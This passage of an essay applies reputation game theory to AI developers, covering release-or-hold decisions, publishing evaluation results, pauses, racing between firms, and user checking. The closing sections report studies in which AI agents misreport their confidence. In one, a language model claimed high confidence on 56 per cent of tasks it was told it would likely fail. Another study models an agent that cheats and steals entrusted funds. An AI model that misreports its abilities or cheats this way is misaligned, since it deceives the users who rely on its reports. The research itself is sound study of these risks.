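The mapping also assumes that a developer loses business when its models do harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) instead assumes that the firms building products on a developer's model bear all the reputational losses and penalties, because the developer doesn't fully control how they train and deploy it. The developer then gains from safety only if those firms will pay for it. The assumption seems realistic when a shop's chatbot gives a customer bad advice, but less so when a model helps someone attack a power grid.

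### Release or hold

Suppose a developer tests each new model and then releases it or holds it back. The tests show danger 20 per cent of the time. Observers either rely on the developer or restrict its model, for example by keeping it away from sensitive work. They later see which models it released, but not the test results. The developer's payoff is listed first.

| | Tests show no danger | Tests show danger |
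|---|---|---|
| Release, observers rely | 3, 1 | 2, −10 |
| Release, observers restrict | 1.5, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Hold | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the developer releases everything, relying on it is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 to observers. They therefore restrict its models, and the developer earns 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, its minmax payoff. If it could commit to holding every dangerous model, relying on it would be worth 0.8 to observers, and the developer would earn 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

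Without a binding promise, observers know only that the developer releases 80 per cent of its models. A developer that released 80 per cent at random would have the same record, and relying on that developer would be worth −0.96. Observers who suspect random release can restrict the models forever, so the older guarantee is only 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, which is less than the developer gets by releasing everything.

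The exchange test removes this suspicion. Suppose the developer has released a dangerous model on one occasion and held a safe one on another. If it had done the reverse, it would have earned 3 instead of 2, or 1.5 instead of 1 if observers restricted its models. It would have released the same number of models, so observers would not have noticed. A strategic developer therefore never releases dangerous models while holding safe ones. The policy passes the test, and a patient developer secures 2.4 if observers think it may be committed to the policy and suspect no other fixed policy with the same record.

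A developer that holds back one model in five because it misses its deadlines would have the same record as a careful developer. If a fifth of committed developers are like this and the rest are careful, Luo and Wolitzky's salience bound gives 1.87 instead of 2.4.

Observers will rely on a developer as long as it releases no more than 40 per cent of its dangerous models, because relying is then worth at least 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 10 = 0. At that limit the developer earns 2.56, which is about the most it can get in any equilibrium when commitment types are rare. A developer can therefore have a profitable reputation and still release some dangerous models. Observers will tolerate even more dangerous releases if part of the harm falls on people who are neither customers nor citizens of the governments that watch the developer.

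### When the riskier model earns more

Now suppose the developer earns 4 from a dangerous release when observers rely on it and 2 when they restrict it. This may be more realistic, because a model that is more useful to its users is often more useful to criminals too.

The developer now gains 1 by releasing the dangerous model and holding the safe one, so its policy fails the exchange test. If it releases any safe models, it also releases every dangerous one. Observers who are nearly sure it is strategic will restrict whatever it releases. If commitment types are rare, the developer therefore gets about 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.6 in every equilibrium, no matter how patient it is. It would still get 2.4 with a binding promise.

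A small penalty of 1.1 for every dangerous release would restore the guarantee. The developer would then earn 2.9 from a dangerous release when observers relied on it and 0.9 when they didn't. Both are less than it earns from a safe release, so the policy passes again. The developer would still profit by 2.9 from releasing a dangerous model today, and only a penalty above 4 would deter that by itself. The small penalty works in the same way as the prosecutor's small cost of lying.

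A court could impose the penalty only for the dangerous releases it detected. If it detected one in 20, the penalty for each detected release would have to be 22. Observers would also have to know about the penalty and how much the developer earns from each kind of model. They would rely on a developer that earned 2.9 from a dangerous release and restrict one that earned 3.1, and an outsider would struggle to distinguish the two using published accounts.

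### Publishing past test results

Luo and Wolitzky note that the ordinary guarantee applies if observers also learn past test results. A patient developer then secures 2.4 whether a dangerous release is worth 2 or 4, because observers no longer have to infer from its profits which models it held.

There are also far fewer restrictions. Suppose the developer releases every safe model. Observers restrict it only if they expect it to release at least 40 per cent of dangerous ones. Each time they expect this and it holds back a dangerous model, the probability that it is committed rises by a factor of at least 1/0.6. If the probability starts at 1 per cent, this can happen at most nine times. Since one model in five is dangerous, that takes about 45 restricted decisions. When test results are hidden and a dangerous release is worth 2, the relative entropy bound allows up to 177.

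Publishing only the results for the models that the developer released would be enough. The limit would then be about 60 decisions. The results for models it held back could stay secret, which matters because a detailed account of a dangerous model may help someone build one.

The results have to come from someone observers trust. A developer that reports its own results can call a model safe whether or not it is, so observers have little reason to believe it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how outside evaluators could publish findings, from a bare statement that a review took place, which doesn't reveal what the review found, to detailed, regular reports. A standard rating would let outsiders compare developers, provided the assessments were similar enough.

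An agreement could also include an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but still requires it to disclose the purpose and dates of the review. Outsiders could treat silence after a release as bad news if developers blocked only findings of danger, but they couldn't tell what silence meant if developers also blocked findings to protect commercial secrets.

### Pauses as evidence about a developer's methods

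So far, we have assumed that observers know the tests work. If they doubt this, a decision to pause can make them think better or worse of the developer. Suppose they initially put the probability that its methods are sound at 80 per cent. If sound developers pause in 30 per cent of cases and unsound ones in 10 per cent, a pause raises that probability to 92 per cent. If the frequencies are reversed, a pause lowers it to 57 per cent.

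Both patterns are plausible. A sound developer may pause more often because it finds problems that others miss, but an unsound one may also do so because it has more problems or needs an excuse for a late model. Pei suggests that this kind of conflict may explain why patient firms don't build reputations in markets where customers doubt quality. A developer might likewise skip a worthwhile pause because of what people would infer from it.

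Under Pei's theorems, the outcome depends on whether a sound or an unsound developer loses less by being cautious. A sound developer may already have good safeguards and reliable tests and so need only a short pause, while an unsound one has to start from scratch. But a sound developer may also have the best-selling model and lose more from each week of delay, while a developer whose new model is disappointing loses little by waiting.

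Suppose caution costs a patient, sound developer less than it costs an unsound one. As in the product choice game, the sound developer then secures its full payoff if observers start out optimistic about its methods, but gets only its cost advantage if they start out pessimistic and commitment types are rare. If caution costs the sound developer more, it may gain nothing from being careful.

A developer can therefore benefit from choosing precautions that burden it less if its methods are sound. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies a similar choice for a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI and wants to reassure another state so that it does not attack first. It compares four kinds of signal, including sunk costs, which the state bears whatever it does later, and tying hands, which penalizes the state if it breaks its word. A pause is mostly a sunk cost. Admitting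 outside evaluators is closer to tying hands, because it hurts the developer most when they find something wrong. By Pei's reasoning, admitting evaluators is therefore the safer way to build a reputation.

### Few decisions and changing policies

A restaurant gets thousands of visits, but a developer may release only a few important models a year. The next table shows the payoff the developer is guaranteed if it discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, observers start with a 1 per cent chance that it is committed, and a dangerous release is worth 2. An entry of 1.40, the minmax payoff, means that the reputation guarantees nothing extra.

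| Release decisions per year | Test results hidden | Outsiders learn past test results |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.95 |
| 50 | 2.03 | 2.29 |

These are lower bounds, so a developer may do better. But with ten decisions a year, nearly 18 years could pass before observers had used up the 177 restrictions, and few people would plan that far ahead in AI. A developer could speed this up by building its record on smaller decisions, such as monthly updates, if observers believed it treated those decisions like major releases.

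The calculation also assumes that observers know how often tests should show danger and when the developer had to decide whether to release a model. In practice, observers who see a developer release four models in a year may not know whether it also withheld one.

A more basic problem is that developers can rewrite their policies, whereas a commitment type never changes its policy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an analysis of AI governance, points out that laboratories have no forum to which they must justify safety decisions, and that when one weakens its standards, others have a commercial reason to follow.

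Suppose observers suspect that a developer will follow its policy until doing so becomes very expensive, and then change the text. If one dangerous model in ten is valuable enough to trigger a change, such a case arises on average once in 50 decisions, so there is a 36 per cent chance that 50 decisions include none. If they include none, the developer's record is identical to that of one that would never give in. More transparency about ordinary releases doesn't help, because the two developers behave differently only when following the policy is very expensive.

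A developer could instead seek a reputation for keeping its word, as in Fudenberg, Gao and Pei's model, and announce each change in advance. Observers would then need to be able to check every promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored companies on their 2023 promises, likewise concluded that future commitments need to be clearly defined and publicly verifiable.

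### Disasters

The example assumes a bad but bearable harm of −10. If the harm were −1,000 instead, observers would restrict a developer that they expected to release even 0.4 per cent of its dangerous models. With a 1 per cent prior and published test results, they could then restrict the developer at up to about 5,700 decisions before its record reassured them. With hidden results, the bound rises to more than two million. A reputation built from a short record is therefore least useful for the harms that people worry about most. Observers facing such harms need direct evidence about each model, or a reason to be nearly certain from the start that the developer is careful.

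A disaster could also put the developer out of business. At δ = 0.99, future earnings of 2.4 per period are worth about 238 today, so a 1 per cent chance of losing them costs about 2.4, which is more than the extra profit from the dangerous release. But Luo and Wolitzky's theorem no longer strictly applies, because exchanging a safe release for a dangerous one now changes the developer's future. The developer also has less to lose if it expects a rival's model to cause the disaster anyway.

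### Rivals who are equally patient

Rivals also watch a developer's conduct, but they have long futures, so the guarantees for short-run observers don't cover them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-maximising firms that can develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety research advances at a fixed speed between zero and that maximum. When the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk does not fall as the gap grows. A firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them by a smaller proportion.

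The model has no commitment types. Firms may hold back because each expects the other to do so. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader may pause to let the follower catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety research does. In the racing equilibrium, both always go at full speed.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate 2, its rival's lowers them at rate 1, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. One unit of time is then long enough for a firm racing against a stationary rival to multiply its profits by about seven. With a constant hazard rate once capability is ahead of safety, the results are:

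- Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Either firm could race alone and earn at least as much as if both raced, which is more than both would earn by pacing.
- From 0.5 to 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone if its rival will race regardless.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never did.

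A hazard rate of 0.5 means a 39 per cent chance of disaster within one unit of time, so purely commercial firms may race at risks that most other people would find intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they also cared about harm to society. Faster safety research and greater patience also favour pacing.

Pacing is harder when a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, because the firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 3, the firms can sustain pacing at a hazard rate of 0.9 if the delay is at most 0.61 units of time. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the delay can be at most 0.09. Early disclosure therefore matters most when the firms see the danger as moderate.

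In their earlier paper *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust that the rival is rational, two rational firms may stop immediately or race to ruin, depending on the equilibrium. At high levels, the chance that they race forever falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational, so raising those odds tenfold cuts it roughly a hundredfold. A developer's record of restraint could therefore be valuable if it convinced a rival that the developer would stop at all, even if the rival still had doubts about the details of the developer's policy.

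### Users who can check

The calculations so far assume that looking at the record doesn't reduce an observer's payoff. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) assumes that checking does reduce it, and defines trust as checking less often. Developers in the model are either always safe or always unsafe. Users may adopt a product unconditionally, never adopt it, or decide based on what they see. Under one strategy, users check every time until they have seen several safe rounds in a row, and then check only occasionally. Users and developers copy strategies that do well or, in another version, learn by trial and error, rather than calculating equilibria.

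Suppose adoption is worth 4 to a developer, safety costs 1, the penalty for an unsafe product is 0.5 and the relationship lasts ten rounds. If all users check and leave after one unsafe round, an unsafe developer averages 0.35 per round and a safe one averages 3. If all users adopt without checking, the unsafe developer averages 3.5. Unsafe development becomes more profitable once about 84 per cent of users have stopped checking. Users have a reason to stop checking as long as most products are safe.

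Bashir and colleagues find three long-run outcomes: unsafe products that nobody adopts, unsafe products that many people adopt, and safe products that many people adopt. The safe outcome requires a penalty larger than the cost of safety and checks easy enough for users to make at least occasionally. A smaller penalty was enough in the release example because observers there always used the record. The earlier *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) found that occasional checking can work even against partners who build trust to exploit it, though it did not specifically model AI developers.

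*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) assumes that others trust a laboratory's commitment to wait a set period before releasing a model that can find software vulnerabilities. Under this assumption, an intermediate delay is best only if the cost of waiting lies within a certain range. The result helps identify a good policy, but the laboratory would still need a way to make its commitment credible.

### When the AI system has the reputation

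An AI agent that sells its services may also have a reputation separate from its developer's. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that knows whether it is likely to complete a task and reports high or low confidence. The user then delegates the task for a fee or does it herself. She doesn't know how able the agent is or whether it is honest, and she sees how well it performs only if she delegates.

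Honest reporting by a strategic agent is never an equilibrium in their two-period game. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck for any failure that followed a confident report, so the agent could bluff without damaging its reputation for honesty. An agent that expects to fail may also report low confidence in order to lose the job and hide the evidence. The fee is the same for easy and hard tasks, so reports alone would also fail Luo and Wolitzky's exchange test. In the last period, the agent also has no reputation left to protect.

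Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. The model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. The researchers estimate that its reporting would eliminate 68 per cent of the gains from delegation. Most of that loss would remain even if users fully understood how the agent behaved, because its reports no longer contained the information they needed.

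Agents may also abandon a bad name. In *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), a good record brings an agent more business but gives it more to steal. The agent can cheat once, take part of the money entrusted to it and start again with a damaged or new identity. At δ = 0.99, an agent that earns 1 per period loses about 99 if cheating ends its career, but only about 18 if it can rebuild its reputation in 20 periods. A deposit that it forfeits for cheating adds to the loss, but makes honest work more expensive. Large developers can't change their names so easily, because they would have to move their staff, computers and contracts.

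Simulated markets suggest that language models behave differently when they can be identified. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), models playing experts were significantly less likely to undertreat or overcharge AI customers who could identify them. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) had language models play users, developers and regulators. Repeating the game changed how GPT-4o played it, and cooperation by developers and regulators started high but tended to decline.

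These models may not respond to incentives as the theorems assume. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) warns that an AI seller's behaviour depends on its prompt, so a penalty designed for a perfectly rational seller may fail to change it. The platform in that paper also sees only noisy and biased complaints. For an AI like that seller, the exchange test would have to use measured behaviour, because observers could not tell from its payoffs alone which of its reports to believe.
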